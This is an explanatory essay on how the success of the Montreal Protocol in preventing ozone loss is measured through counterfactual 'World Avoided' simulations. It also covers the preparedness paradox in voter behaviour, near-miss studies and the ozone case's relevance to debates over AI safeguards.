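# The ozone "World Avoided" studies and the problem of showing that AI prevention worked

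## The ozone treaty and what can be seen of its success

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty under which governments phased out ozone-depleting substances, the chlorine- and bromine-containing chemicals, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), that destroy ozone in the stratosphere. Its main achievement was preventing harm. An Earth Negotiations Bulletin analysis, summarised by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), credits the treaty with sheltering humanity from "most of the dire consequences" of ozone loss, but nobody can measure consequences that did not occur. People who want laws and safeguards against serious harm from AI now cite the case because they expect that, if the safeguards work, there may likewise be little evidence that anyone needed them.

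### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs most of the sun's UVB radiation. UVB is the part of ultraviolet light that burns skin, contributes to skin cancer and cataracts, and damages crops.

CFCs do not burn, corrode or poison, so manufacturers put them in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning solvents. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down either, and they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A free chlorine atom pulls one oxygen atom away from an ozone molecule, which leaves ordinary oxygen and a molecule of chlorine monoxide. When the chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygens pair off and the chlorine is free again:

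Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Adding the two equations cancels the chlorine and leaves O₃ + O → 2 O₂. Chemists call this a catalytic cycle because the chlorine drives the reaction without being used up. One chlorine atom can repeat the cycle thousands of times before it ends up in a less reactive compound such as hydrogen chloride, so a few parts per billion of chlorine can affect the whole ozone layer.

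A more destructive version of the same chemistry occurs over Antarctica. In winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex isolates the air over the continent, which gets cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere. On the surfaces of the cloud particles, the less reactive chlorine compounds turn back into forms that sunlight can easily split. When the sun returns in August and September, ozone is destroyed quickly. The damage is seasonal, and its extent depends on the weather as well as the amount of chlorine, which makes it hard to judge the recovery from a single year.

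Scientists measure the amount of ozone overhead in Dobson units (DU). One hundred units would form a layer one millimetre thick at standard temperature and pressure. The global average in 1980 was about 310 DU, equivalent to a layer about three millimetres thick. The ozone "hole" is the region where the amount overhead falls below 220 DU, the threshold that Kovac gives in *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*. The hole still contains some ozone and has no sharp edge.

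### From a warning to a phase-out

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper arguing that CFCs would reach the stratosphere and release chlorine there. They had no observations of ozone loss and relied on laboratory chemistry, production figures, and the finding that CFCs were accumulating in the air, where no known process near the ground removed them.

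Some governments acted on that alone. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. These measures were cheap because substitutes for spray propellants were easy to find. But other uses of CFCs expanded, and by the early 1980s production was growing again. Meanwhile, the theory seemed to be getting less alarming. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually remove about 16 percent of the world's ozone, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 percent.

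In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had dropped by about a third, from around 300 DU to around 200, mostly since the mid-1970s. Satellite data confirmed that the loss covered the whole continent. Nobody had predicted it, because the models of the time simulated chlorine thinning the layer gradually, mostly at high altitude, and left out the reactions on polar clouds.

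Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. There is some dispute over how far it counts as prevention based on theory. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later stressed that the negotiators were acting against an unproven danger. Scientists were indeed still arguing in 1987 over whether chlorine or unusual winds had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Research flights from southern Chile that August and September found that chlorine monoxide rose steeply where ozone fell, but the results came too late to shape the treaty's text. Still, the hole had been public knowledge for two years when the delegates met, and it very likely influenced them and their governments. The damage they were responding to was large and visible, and its cause was probable but not settled.

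The first version of the treaty was also modest. It required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century and to freeze their consumption of halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. Stronger measures came after the flights had established the cause. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996; developing countries had until 2010. A 2016 amendment, agreed in Kigali, covers hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs and don't destroy ozone but warm the climate. Every country has ratified the Protocol. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, reported in November 2026 that the parties had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

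The theory came first, followed by weak measures, visible damage, and then a treaty that halved emissions. The phase-out came only after proof of the cause. This order complicates using the ozone case as a model of acting before harm appears.

### The measured recovery

Total chlorine from these chemicals in the lower atmosphere peaked in the early 1990s. Air takes several years to reach the polar stratosphere, so the peak over Antarctica came later, around 2000. Levels there have since fallen about a third of the way back to where they were before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The decline is slow because CFCs survive in the air for decades and old stocks still leak. Axios reported in *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) that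 banned chemicals remain in building insulation and landfills.

The ozone hole still opens every southern spring, and the last two differed enough to make the recovery awkward to explain to the public. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026). Its ozone mass deficit, which is the weight of ozone missing below the 220 DU threshold, peaked at 36.7 million tons, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, put its average extent between 7 September and 13 October at 25 million square kilometres, more than twice the area of the United States, and its largest extent at about 90 percent of the record set in September 2000. The ozone column over the South Pole fell to 105 DU.

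Chlorine levels hardly change from one year to the next, so weather caused almost all of that swing. NOAA's scientists traced it to the planetary-scale waves that normally rise from the lower atmosphere and disturb the vortex. These waves were unusually weak in August and September 2026, so a larger area stayed cold enough for ozone destruction. The loss within the hole was less severe than in the record years of one or two decades ago.

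With noise of that size, a rise in ozone over a few years proves little, and even a long rise might have a cause other than the treaty. The best test so far is *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, published in 2025 by Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues, which used a method climate scientists use to separate human influence from natural variation. The team used model simulations to work out the pattern that falling levels of ozone-depleting substances should produce, month by month and height by height. They then looked for that pattern in satellite measurements from 2005 onward and compared its strength with what natural variability in the models could produce. By 2018 the match was strong enough for them to attribute the recovery mainly to the fall in these chemicals with 95 percent confidence. A shift in winds or temperatures could also raise ozone, but probably not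 at the same heights and in the same months.

Not all the evidence shows recovery. In 2023 Hannah Kessenich and colleagues at the University of Otago reported that ozone in the middle of the October hole had fallen by 26 percent since 2004, although early spring showed signs of improvement. They linked the fall to changes in how air descends inside the vortex and did not blame a failure of the treaty. Their result is compatible with a real chemical recovery that air movement partly hides at some heights and in some months. It also suggests that two honest analysts could easily disagree about whether the same hole is healing or getting worse.

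Full recovery usually means a return to the ozone levels of 1980. WMO and the UN Environment Programme assess the science every four years, and in 2022 they projected that return by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies stay in place. NOAA's page for the next assessment, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), lists the executive summary as available and the full report for the end of the year. The dates could slip partly because the treaty lets companies go on making some ozone-depleting substances as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. Governments assumed that very little would escape, but more does. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, estimate that these leaks could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by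 about seven years, with a range of six to eleven.

Measurements have also revealed violations. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11, a chemical used mostly to make insulating foam, had fallen only about half as fast since 2012 as in the decade before. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so someone was most likely making it in secret. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found foam manufacturers in China who admitted using it. The following year Matthew Rigby and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the extra emissions to eastern China. Chinese authorities stepped up inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

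That episode is strong evidence that the treaty has an effect. When producers broke the rules, the effect appeared in the air within a few years, and it went away when they stopped. But Rigby's team could locate the source only because two stations happened to be downwind, and much of the world has no stations. In November 2026 the treaty's parties discussed new ones, particularly for the Global South, but could not agree on how to run them. They are also still trying to explain why the air contains more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that the treaty controls, than countries' reports imply. The existing network is also shrinking. WMO warned in September, as Arete News reported in *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026), that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing.

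### The harm that never came

All of these measurements concern damage that occurred and is now slowly healing. They cover the hole that opened around 1980, its size each year since, and the chemicals that caused it. Instruments cannot measure the larger loss that would have followed if CFC production had kept growing, because that loss never happened.

Describing that loss requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened if an action had not been taken. NOAA's report on the 2026 hole includes a small one. In it Paul Newman, who led NASA's ozone research team for many years, said the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances were as abundant as at their peak in 2000. This claim is fairly safe, because the atmosphere once held that much chlorine and scientists observed the effects. But the comparison leaves out most of what the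 treaty prevented, because the treaty had already limited the peak. By 2000 the Protocol had been in force for eleven years and rich countries had all but stopped making CFCs.

Outside the polar regions the ozone layer thinned by only a few percent, and most people never noticed any effect on their lives. That experience is consistent with governments having stopped a disaster in time, but also with there never having been much of a disaster to stop. The preparedness paradox is the tendency to conclude from the success of precautions that the danger was never serious. Some commentators already describe the ozone hole as a scare that passed.

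The ozone case offers visible evidence of the danger, which other successes of prevention may lack. The ozone hole appears every spring and shows what chlorine can do at the concentrations the atmosphere actually reached. It can't show what two, three or ten times as much chlorine would have done, or how much of the world would have been affected. No year on record had that much chlorine, so researchers have had to simulate one, as Newman and colleagues did in 2009.

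## Simulations of a world without ozone regulation

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer ...?*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a "world avoided", modeling the atmosphere to 2065 as if nobody had ever restricted ozone-depleting substances. Newman told NASA, his employer, that the motive was accountability, because ozone scientists now had to ask whether they had been right and whether the regulations had worked.

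### The model and its four runs

The team used a chemistry-climate computer model, which generates its own weather by simulating how chemistry, temperature and winds affect one another. Ozone absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it. If much of it disappears, the stratosphere cools, the winds shift and chemical reactions run at different speeds, which changes the ozone again. A model with fixed weather would leave out these effects. The drawback is computing time, which came to months for the world-avoided run.

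Newman's team compared four runs. One reproduced the past, using the amounts of chlorine and bromine that had actually been in the air, and so gave the team something to check against measurements. Another continued into the future with the treaty in force. A third held ozone-depleting substances at their 1960 level, which showed what rising greenhouse gases would do to ozone on their own. The world-avoided run started in 1974, the year of Molina and Rowland's warning, and let production grow by 3 percent a year:

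P(t) = P(1974) × 1.03^(t − 1974)

At that rate, production doubles about every 23 years, reaching roughly four times its 1974 level by 2020 and fifteen times by 2065. The assumed growth was slow by the standards of the time. Before 1974, production of the main CFCs had been growing by 12 to 17 percent a year, which doubles it every four to six years.

### How the simulated ozone layer failed

By 2020, average global ozone in the simulation had fallen 17 percent below its 1980 level. Severe depletion near the poles, which in reality is seasonal, lasted all year. By about 2040 the global average had dropped below 220 DU, the level that defines the hole over Antarctica. By 2065 it was 67 percent below the 1980 level, at roughly 100 DU.

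In the simulation, ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere held steady until about 2053, but almost none was left by 2058. Extrapolating the tropical trend from the 2040s would not have predicted this collapse. The same chemistry that causes the Antarctic ozone hole destroyed the ozone. That chemistry needs very cold air, and the tropics became cold enough because the circulation changed. Air rises slowly into the stratosphere over the tropics, spreads towards the poles and sinks. As ozone loss altered temperatures and winds, this upward flow strengthened. Rising air expands and cools, so the tropical lower stratosphere grew colder until the Antarctic reactions could start there too. As ozone disappeared, the air absorbed less sunlight and cooled further.

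At ground level, the radiation that causes sunburn more than doubled in the northern mid-latitude summer by 2060. The midsummer UV index passed 30 by 2065, on a scale where 11 counts as extreme. A fair-skinned person would have burned in about 5 minutes instead of 15.

The team acknowledged as a limitation that the simulated ocean could not respond to changes in the air above it, because they supplied sea-surface temperatures from outside the model. CFCs are strong greenhouse gases and in such quantities would have warmed the oceans considerably. The run is therefore a poor guide to surface climate.

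A harder problem is that no atmosphere on record resembles the simulated 2050s. Agreement between models gives some reassurance. Michael Prather and colleagues discussed the consequences of having no treaty in 1996, Olaf Morgenstern and colleagues simulated the year 2030 in 2008, and Rolando Garcia and colleagues used a different chemistry-climate model in 2012 to study the chemistry of the collapse. But models that agree can share a weakness. Davis, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainties in recent tropical stratospheric and tropospheric ozone changes restrict our understanding*, compared two generations of these models with satellite records for the tropics since 2000. The models did fairly well on total ozone, with increases of 1.6 and 2.5 DU, but they did not match the records in separate layers, and the satellite records disagreed with one another. Errors of a few DU hardly matter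 beside a loss of 200 DU, but they do suggest caution about the exact date of a collapse that starts in one layer of the tropical atmosphere.

### A shorter test with recorded weather

In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015) addressed the smaller problem of how much worse ozone depletion would have been by 2013 without the protocol. They used a chemical transport model, a computer model of atmospheric chemistry driven by recorded weather. A chemistry-climate model generates its own weather, so it cannot show what would have happened in a particular year. Such models also often have temperature errors, which matter because polar ozone loss depends heavily on cold.

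The team ran their model twice over 1979 to 2013. One run used the measured concentrations of ozone-depleting substances. The other was identical until 1987, after which production of these substances grew by 3 percent a year. The run with real concentrations came within a few DU of satellite measurements in the middle latitudes and the Arctic spring, and within 10 DU in the tropics. This agreement is much of the reason to trust the other run, since the two differ only in their chlorine and bromine.

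The Arctic stratosphere was exceptionally cold in the winter of 2010–11, and ozone there fell to about 230 DU, just above the threshold for a hole. The model reproduced this drop. When it simulated the same winter's weather with unregulated chlorine, ozone fell below 120 DU and stayed low for months instead of weeks. The resulting Arctic hole covered nearly 20 million square kilometres, about the size of the Antarctic holes of the 1990s. Smaller Arctic holes would have formed regularly.

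The Antarctic ozone hole would have been about 40 percent larger by 2013, at more than 37 million square kilometres. It could not have become much deeper at its core, because practically all the ozone in the lower stratosphere there already disappears by early October. Additional chlorine could only destroy ozone further out, at other heights or for more of the year.

The effects over populated regions were smaller. Ozone over the northern middle latitudes would have fallen by about 15 percent by 2013, more than double the actual decline. Sunburning radiation would have been 8 to 12 percent higher in the most populated parts of Australia and New Zealand, and over 14 percent higher in northern Europe. Chipperfield and colleagues cite an estimate that a 5 percent increase in this radiation raises the incidence of one common skin cancer by about 15 percent and another by about 8 percent, if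 people don't change their habits in the sun. The effect on melanoma, which is more often fatal, is less certain.

Recorded weather also cannot include the way heavier ozone loss would have cooled the Antarctic stratosphere and prolonged the hole. The team therefore expected their Antarctic figures to be slightly too low. This limitation seems acceptable over 26 years but would not be over 90, and a model of this kind could never have shown the tropical collapse.

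### Plants, carbon and warming

Young, Harper and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, estimated how much less carbon plants would absorb without the treaty. They simulated a world-avoided atmosphere to 2100, again with 3 percent growth from 1974. By then average ozone was down to 90 DU, against 325 DU with the treaty. They used the ozone levels to calculate how much ultraviolet light would reach plants, and from that the loss in carbon uptake. Their central assumption was that every 10 percent increase in plant-damaging radiation cuts uptake by 3 percent.

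By the last two decades of the century, plants and soils in the simulation held 580 billion tonnes less carbon than in the run with the treaty. Much of that carbon stayed in the air as carbon dioxide, which reached 827 parts per million instead of 636 and added about 0.85°C of warming. The greenhouse effect of the CFCs themselves added another 1.7°C, for a total of about 2.5°C.

The least certain part of the simulation is how plants respond to ultraviolet radiation. Field experiments have mostly tested radiation up to twice the normal level, and the simulation reaches about four and a half times. Young and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with the plant response at a tenth of its assumed strength. The extra carbon dioxide still caused 0.5°C of warming, because small yearly losses add up over decades. They call the result an order-of-magnitude estimate, which seems right because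 only the direction of the effect is fairly secure, not the figure of 0.85°C.

Lancaster University's publicity piece, *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming*, was less careful about timing. It opens with the claim that without the ban "we would already be facing" a scorched earth, but in the simulation many of the effects on the carbon cycle become evident only from the 2040s.

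In a 2023 study, a team led by Mark England of the University of Exeter applied the method to Arctic sea ice and concluded that the treaty had delayed the first ice-free Arctic summer by up to 15 years (reported in World Economic Forum, 2023).

### The choice of baseline

These figures all depend on a baseline scenario, the assumption about how emissions would have grown without action. Newman's baseline starts in 1974, so along with the treaty it removes the aerosol bans of 1978 and the decisions of companies that dropped CFC sprays to protect their image. Those early reactions had an effect before any treaty was in force. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, describe CFC production as growing geometrically until the early 1970s and then more slowly until 1987. The 67 percent loss is therefore an estimate of what the world's whole response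 to the science prevented. Even an admiring review, *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), gives part of the credit to "complementary actions by citizen and corporate leaders".

It is harder to argue that a 3 percent growth rate is too high for the early years. Young and colleagues point out that real CFC levels at first rose faster than in their world-avoided run.

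The assumption that emissions would have kept growing is much harder to defend for later decades. Chipperfield and colleagues thought it "quite unlikely" that such growth would have continued until the middle of the century without some policy response, because evidence of damage would have built up. Their simulation produced an Arctic ozone hole in 2011 as large as the Antarctic one, which northern governments would have found very difficult to ignore. Young and colleagues also consider their own projections for 2100 unlikely, even in a world without the 1987 treaty, and suggest simulating a delayed treaty instead.

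A delayed treaty does look like the most plausible alternative, and the delay could still have been costly. Suppose a gas enters the air at a rate E and survives there for τ years on average. The amount in the air, C, then changes as

dC/dt = E − C/τ

and stops rising only when C reaches E × τ. For the two main CFCs τ is roughly 50 and 100 years, and in 1987 the air held far less than that ceiling. So chlorine would have gone on rising for decades even if producers had merely held their output constant. A lower growth rate pushes the worst results later, and any path without deep cuts still ends with more chlorine than the atmosphere has ever held.

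People who say that the treaty saved the ozone layer usually make three claims: that the chemicals were dangerous, that cutting them averted harm, and that the treaty caused the cuts. The simulations are strong evidence of the danger, since several models produce severe ozone loss when chlorine rises and Chipperfield's model closely matched satellite measurements. They are also good evidence that the cuts averted harm, although the amount varies with the baseline. They provide almost no evidence that the treaty caused the cuts, because atmospheric models don't include governments or companies and the modellers themselves chose how fast production would grow.

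### How much the treaty itself caused

Some economists have argued that the Montreal Protocol changed little. Their argument draws on a 1994 theory by Scott Barrett. No authority can force a country into a treaty, so countries join only if membership suits them. A treaty will attract many members only when cutting pollution is cheap compared with the benefit to each country, but in that case each country would have made most of the cuts anyway. On this reasoning, the Protocol's wide membership is a reason to doubt that it achieved much.

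Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, tested whether countries were acting in their own interest when they cut CFC emissions in the late 1980s. In theory, if each country did what suited it given what others did, the size of the cuts should rise almost in a straight line with national income. After allowing for differences such as political freedom, they found that it did. Countries that had not yet ratified the Montreal Protocol had also cut their emissions, by 41 percent on average.

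Swanson and Mason offer another explanation for those cuts. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and later access to a fund, provided they used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person. Many therefore cut their use to qualify and put off ratifying until they knew what the fund would offer. Developing countries made up only 29 percent of the countries that ratified before the 1990 amendments that created the fund, and 88 percent of those that ratified afterwards. If this is right, the treaty partly caused the cuts made by countries outside it.

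There is also a problem with the data. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, showed that Murdoch and Sandler had used emission figures that were largely estimated. The estimates overstated the cuts, and the estimation method appeared to create the link with income. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the figures that countries had reported to the UN, the straight-line relationship failed. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that policymakers at the time had only the older figures, and that stockpiling could distort the UN figures. The point about stockpiling is reasonable. The other is less convincing, because the test is about how much countries actually cut, and what governments believed about other countries' emissions cannot correct a faulty measure of those cuts. In any case,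 their result covers only the first few years, when the treaty's targets were modest, so it doesn't show that countries would have gone on to a full phase-out.

A related objection is that industry already had substitutes. Members of Young's own team accept a version of it in the World Economic Forum's *Scientists have confirmed that the ozone layer is healing* (2021), which calls alternatives "readily available" and the ozone problem far more straightforward than climate change. Dugoua found otherwise in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023). Manufacturers had started looking for substitutes in the late 1970s but gave up around 1981, when they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. Chemists had identified the most promising molecules, but companies still had to test their toxicity, make them cheaply and redesign equipment to use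 them.

Dugoua counted patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 candidate substitutes, and compared them with those on other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Both counts were low and flat before 1987. Afterwards, patents rose by about 400 percent relative to the comparison group and articles by about 500 percent, or by 135 and 180 percent under a more cautious method. Patents climbed gradually, whereas they should have jumped as soon as governments signed if companies had been hiding finished inventions. This also answers Barrett's theory, since a modest but binding treaty, backed by trade restrictions on countries that stayed out, led companies to do the research that made the next round of cuts affordable.

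The timing leaves some doubt about the treaty's effect. Within months of the signing, scientists established that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole, and the rise in patents became statistically significant only in 1989. The comparison chemicals can rule out a general boom in chemistry, but they can't separate the effect of the treaty from that of the ozone news, because the news didn't affect them. Dugoua found a similar rise for substitutes that were never used in consumer products, which makes pressure from shoppers an unlikely cause. Companies that expected strict national laws after 1988 might have done some of the same research without a treaty.

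Swanson and Mason made the best attempt to measure what the treaty added. They estimated how CFC production varied with income in 29 countries between 1976 and 1988, when governments knew of the danger but acted separately, and projected that pattern to 2050. Production per person rose with income until income reached about $16,000 in 1986 dollars, then fell. Rich countries would therefore have eventually phased out CFCs on their own, but growth in poorer countries would have more than offset this, and world production in 2050 would have been 2.3 to 2.8 times its 1988 level. The estimate is rough because Swanson and Mason had to infer each country's output from its production of related chemicals and assumed that governments would learn nothing more after 1988. It also leaves out China and every country that began production later, which lowers the total.

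Even so, the projection implies average growth of only about 1.5 percent a year. Newman's, Chipperfield's and Young's teams all assumed 3 percent, which would have raised production in 2050 to about six times the 1988 level, so none of their simulations shows how much ozone the treaty alone saved.

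## How people judge a harm that did not happen

When people act on a warning and nothing bad happens, an observer can use probability to work out how much to believe the warning afterward. An example with invented numbers shows how.

The observer starts by giving the threat a 50 percent chance of being real. A real threat causes harm 80 percent of the time if people ignore it and 5 percent of the time if they counter it. A false alarm never causes harm. People take precautions, and no harm follows. The chance that the threat was real is now

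(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.49

An observer who forgets the precautions will use the figure for an ignored threat, which stays quiet only 20 percent of the time:

(0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.17

The preparedness paradox is the forgetful observer's drop to 17 percent. After three quiet years under the same assumptions, that observer would be below 1 percent, while the careful observer would still be at 46 percent.

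When people take good precautions and the harm doesn't happen, that is only very weak evidence against the warning. Someone who thought the warning had a 10 percent chance of being right should now put that chance slightly below 10 percent. Since the probability falls, the people who issued the warning can't cite the absence of harm as evidence that they were right.

How well the observer thinks the precautions worked also matters. Someone who remembers them but believes they only halved the risk, to 40 percent, ends at about 38 percent. The absence of harm alone can't show whether that is a mistake.

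### Credit at elections

If voters reason like the forgetful observer, politicians should get little credit for preventing disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this using the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For about 3,100 counties, they matched the vote for the president's party with disaster damage and federal spending in the three years before each election. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control. They compared each county with itself over time to remove the effect of lasting differences between counties.

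Relief spending won votes for the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Over the period, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated how much damage preparedness prevented. When a county received 1 percent more preparedness money over two election cycles, its damage in the next cycle fell by about 0.1 percent. Disasters did some $47 billion of damage per cycle nationally, so the extra 1 percent, which cost $6.7 million, saved $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved $7.37 within one cycle and about $15 in total, counting later benefits and allowing for interest and wear. Later writers often repeat the $15 figure, but it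 is uncertain. Given statistical error alone, the saving per cycle could be anywhere from under $2 to about $13. The estimate is also an average over past projects, and the next project would probably save less.

Healy and Malhotra considered several explanations for the voting pattern. Preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no votes either, which counts against the idea that voters fail to credit a project because it outlasts the president who paid for it. The form of the spending mattered more, since relief won votes only when it went to individuals, and not when it paid for clearing a whole town's debris. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to tell whether voters would reward it in that form. Healy and Malhotra also suggested that voters can't observe how bad a disaster would have been without the preparation, but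 they had no direct test of this.

In France, Morvan and Paty (2023) similarly found in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* that local prevention plans significantly reduced the cost of disasters to municipal budgets, but that voters did not reward mayors for the plans.

### Voters who do reward prevention

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) got a different answer when they asked Americans directly. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, they surveyed 2,932 adults in 2021. When asked which deserved priority, 69 percent chose prevention and 20 percent chose relief. Participants also judged hypothetical governors running for re-election. Each governor had either raised disaster spending, funded by higher taxes and cuts elsewhere, or declined to. Raising prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. A second survey in 2023, when Covid was less prominent,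 again showed a strong preference for prevention.

Survey respondents don't have to pay for what they support, so the team also looked at real votes. Since 1990, voters had approved 82 percent of the 11 disaster-preparedness referendums that state legislatures had put on general election ballots, compared with 75 percent of legislature-referred referendums on all subjects. With only 11 cases, the difference amounts to less than one referendum. Some of these votes also followed a disaster. Californians approved $4.1 billion in flood-control bonds in 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, and supporters cited Katrina on the ballot itself. Concern about disasters can fade quickly. Healy and Malhotra mention New Orleans polls in which 30 percent of residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two rebuilding priorities in late 2006, but only 2 percent of voters called flood protection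 their top concern in mid-2008. The two questions differed, but probably not by enough to explain the fall.

Voters may like prevention but not hear about it. In the survey, Gilens and colleagues told people what each governor had done. In real life, relief arrives after a disaster that is already in the news, while a flood-control grant attracts little attention. Two other American experiments fit this explanation. In one, described in *Prevention or relief* (2026), participants read about a fictional town facing a flood and supported relief no more than prevention. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* reports the other, which found the public equally interested in both, and argues that politicians are at fault for not using that support.

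Hearing that a politician acted may not be enough. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness*, ran an experiment with 810 people in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year. Each person chose six times between two imaginary candidates for parliament after a flood. The candidates' descriptions varied at random in whether the candidate had worked hard on a preparedness plan and, separately, whether the plan had limited the damage. The descriptions covered relief in the same way.

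Participants rewarded effort on relief more than effort on preparedness, but they rewarded a plan that had limited the damage about as much as relief that had reached the village. Hartmann concludes that voters value prevention but expect it to fail. People who happened to see more cases of successful preparation gave more credit for the effort, which is some evidence that voters could learn that prevention can work. Suspicion of corruption did not seem to explain the result.

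These voters resemble the observer who remembers the precautions but doubts that they did much, and who ends at 38 percent. Voters can learn from publicity that somebody acted, but they also need a believable counterfactual to see that the action worked. Hartmann simply told the participants that the plan had limited the damage, whereas real voters would have to take an expert's word for it.

### Lucky escapes

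Sometimes luck prevents harm. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argued that managers count such near misses as successes and feel safer afterwards. In one of their experiments, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive on in dangerous conditions. All of them saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to take the risk, although the near misses had not made the rover any sturdier.

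A near miss can also make people more careful. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to protect themselves. *Does exposure to natural disasters change the way people vote*, from King's College London, describes research in which insurance enquiries peaked in months when a hurricane had narrowly missed people. They may have become more cautious because a hurricane passing nearby is hard to mistake for evidence of safety.

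Successful prevention differs from a near miss because somebody's work averted the harm, but to an outsider both can look like an ordinary day. *Interpreting Near Misses*, from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, compares safety precautions to snapping one's fingers to keep elephants away. People who have never had a serious accident conclude that there are no elephants, meaning no danger to prevent. They are sometimes right, but the absence of accidents doesn't show whether they are.

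### What people remember about ozone

In July 2022 Matt Walsh, a conservative American commentator, asked his Twitter followers whether they remembered when people told them to panic about the ozone hole and then "suddenly just stopped talking about it". He also said that schoolchildren in the same era had been scared into believing that acid rain was a real and urgent threat, as Bossinakis reported in *Skeptic Gets Demolished For Asking Why The World 'Suddenly' Stopped Caring About* (2022). He clearly meant to imply that the ozone problem had been imaginary.

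The journalist Derek Thompson replied, in a post copied on the website Campfyre, that scientists had discovered the danger, countries had believed them and signed the Montreal Protocol, and CFC use had fallen by 99.7 percent. A note from the same week on Birdwatch, Twitter's system for users to add context to posts, made the same point. The note, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2022), dates the full ban to 1987, a few years too early.

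These replies correct the mistake of forgetting the precautions. In the invented example, that correction would raise Walsh's estimate from 17 percent back to 49. To raise it further, he would need evidence that doesn't depend on the absence of harm, such as the measured ozone loss over Antarctica and the chlorine chemistry that explains it. Thompson's tweet mentioned the scientific discovery but had little room for the evidence behind it.

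It is hard to tell how many people share Walsh's view. Yale researchers found a different confusion in a national survey. Large majorities of Americans thought the ozone hole and aerosol cans cause global warming, according to *Large gaps found in public understanding of climate change* (2010). Skeptical Science, a website about climate research, put the figure for the ozone hole at 73 percent, apparently from the same survey. People who confuse the two problems may well think the ozone problem is still getting worse, which is nearly the opposite of thinking it was never serious.

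A British survey suggests that people also underrate how fast governments acted. In Gapminder's *Survey Results*, only 22 percent of respondents correctly answered that it took 14 years to get from discovering ozone-depleting substances to signing an agreement to ban them. The other choices were 24 and 34 years, and random guessing would have produced about 33 percent correct answers. Neither survey tested whether people believe the danger was real, so Walsh's tweet shows that the preparedness paradox occurs with ozone, but not that most people remember the story that way.

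### The Year 2000 bug

People are more divided in how they remember the Year 2000 computer bug, which some critics of AI warnings now cite as a comparison. To save space, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many systems would read "00" as 1900. Organisations around the world spent several hundred billion dollars checking and repairing software. When 1 January 2000 passed with little disruption, many people decided the problem had been a hoax.

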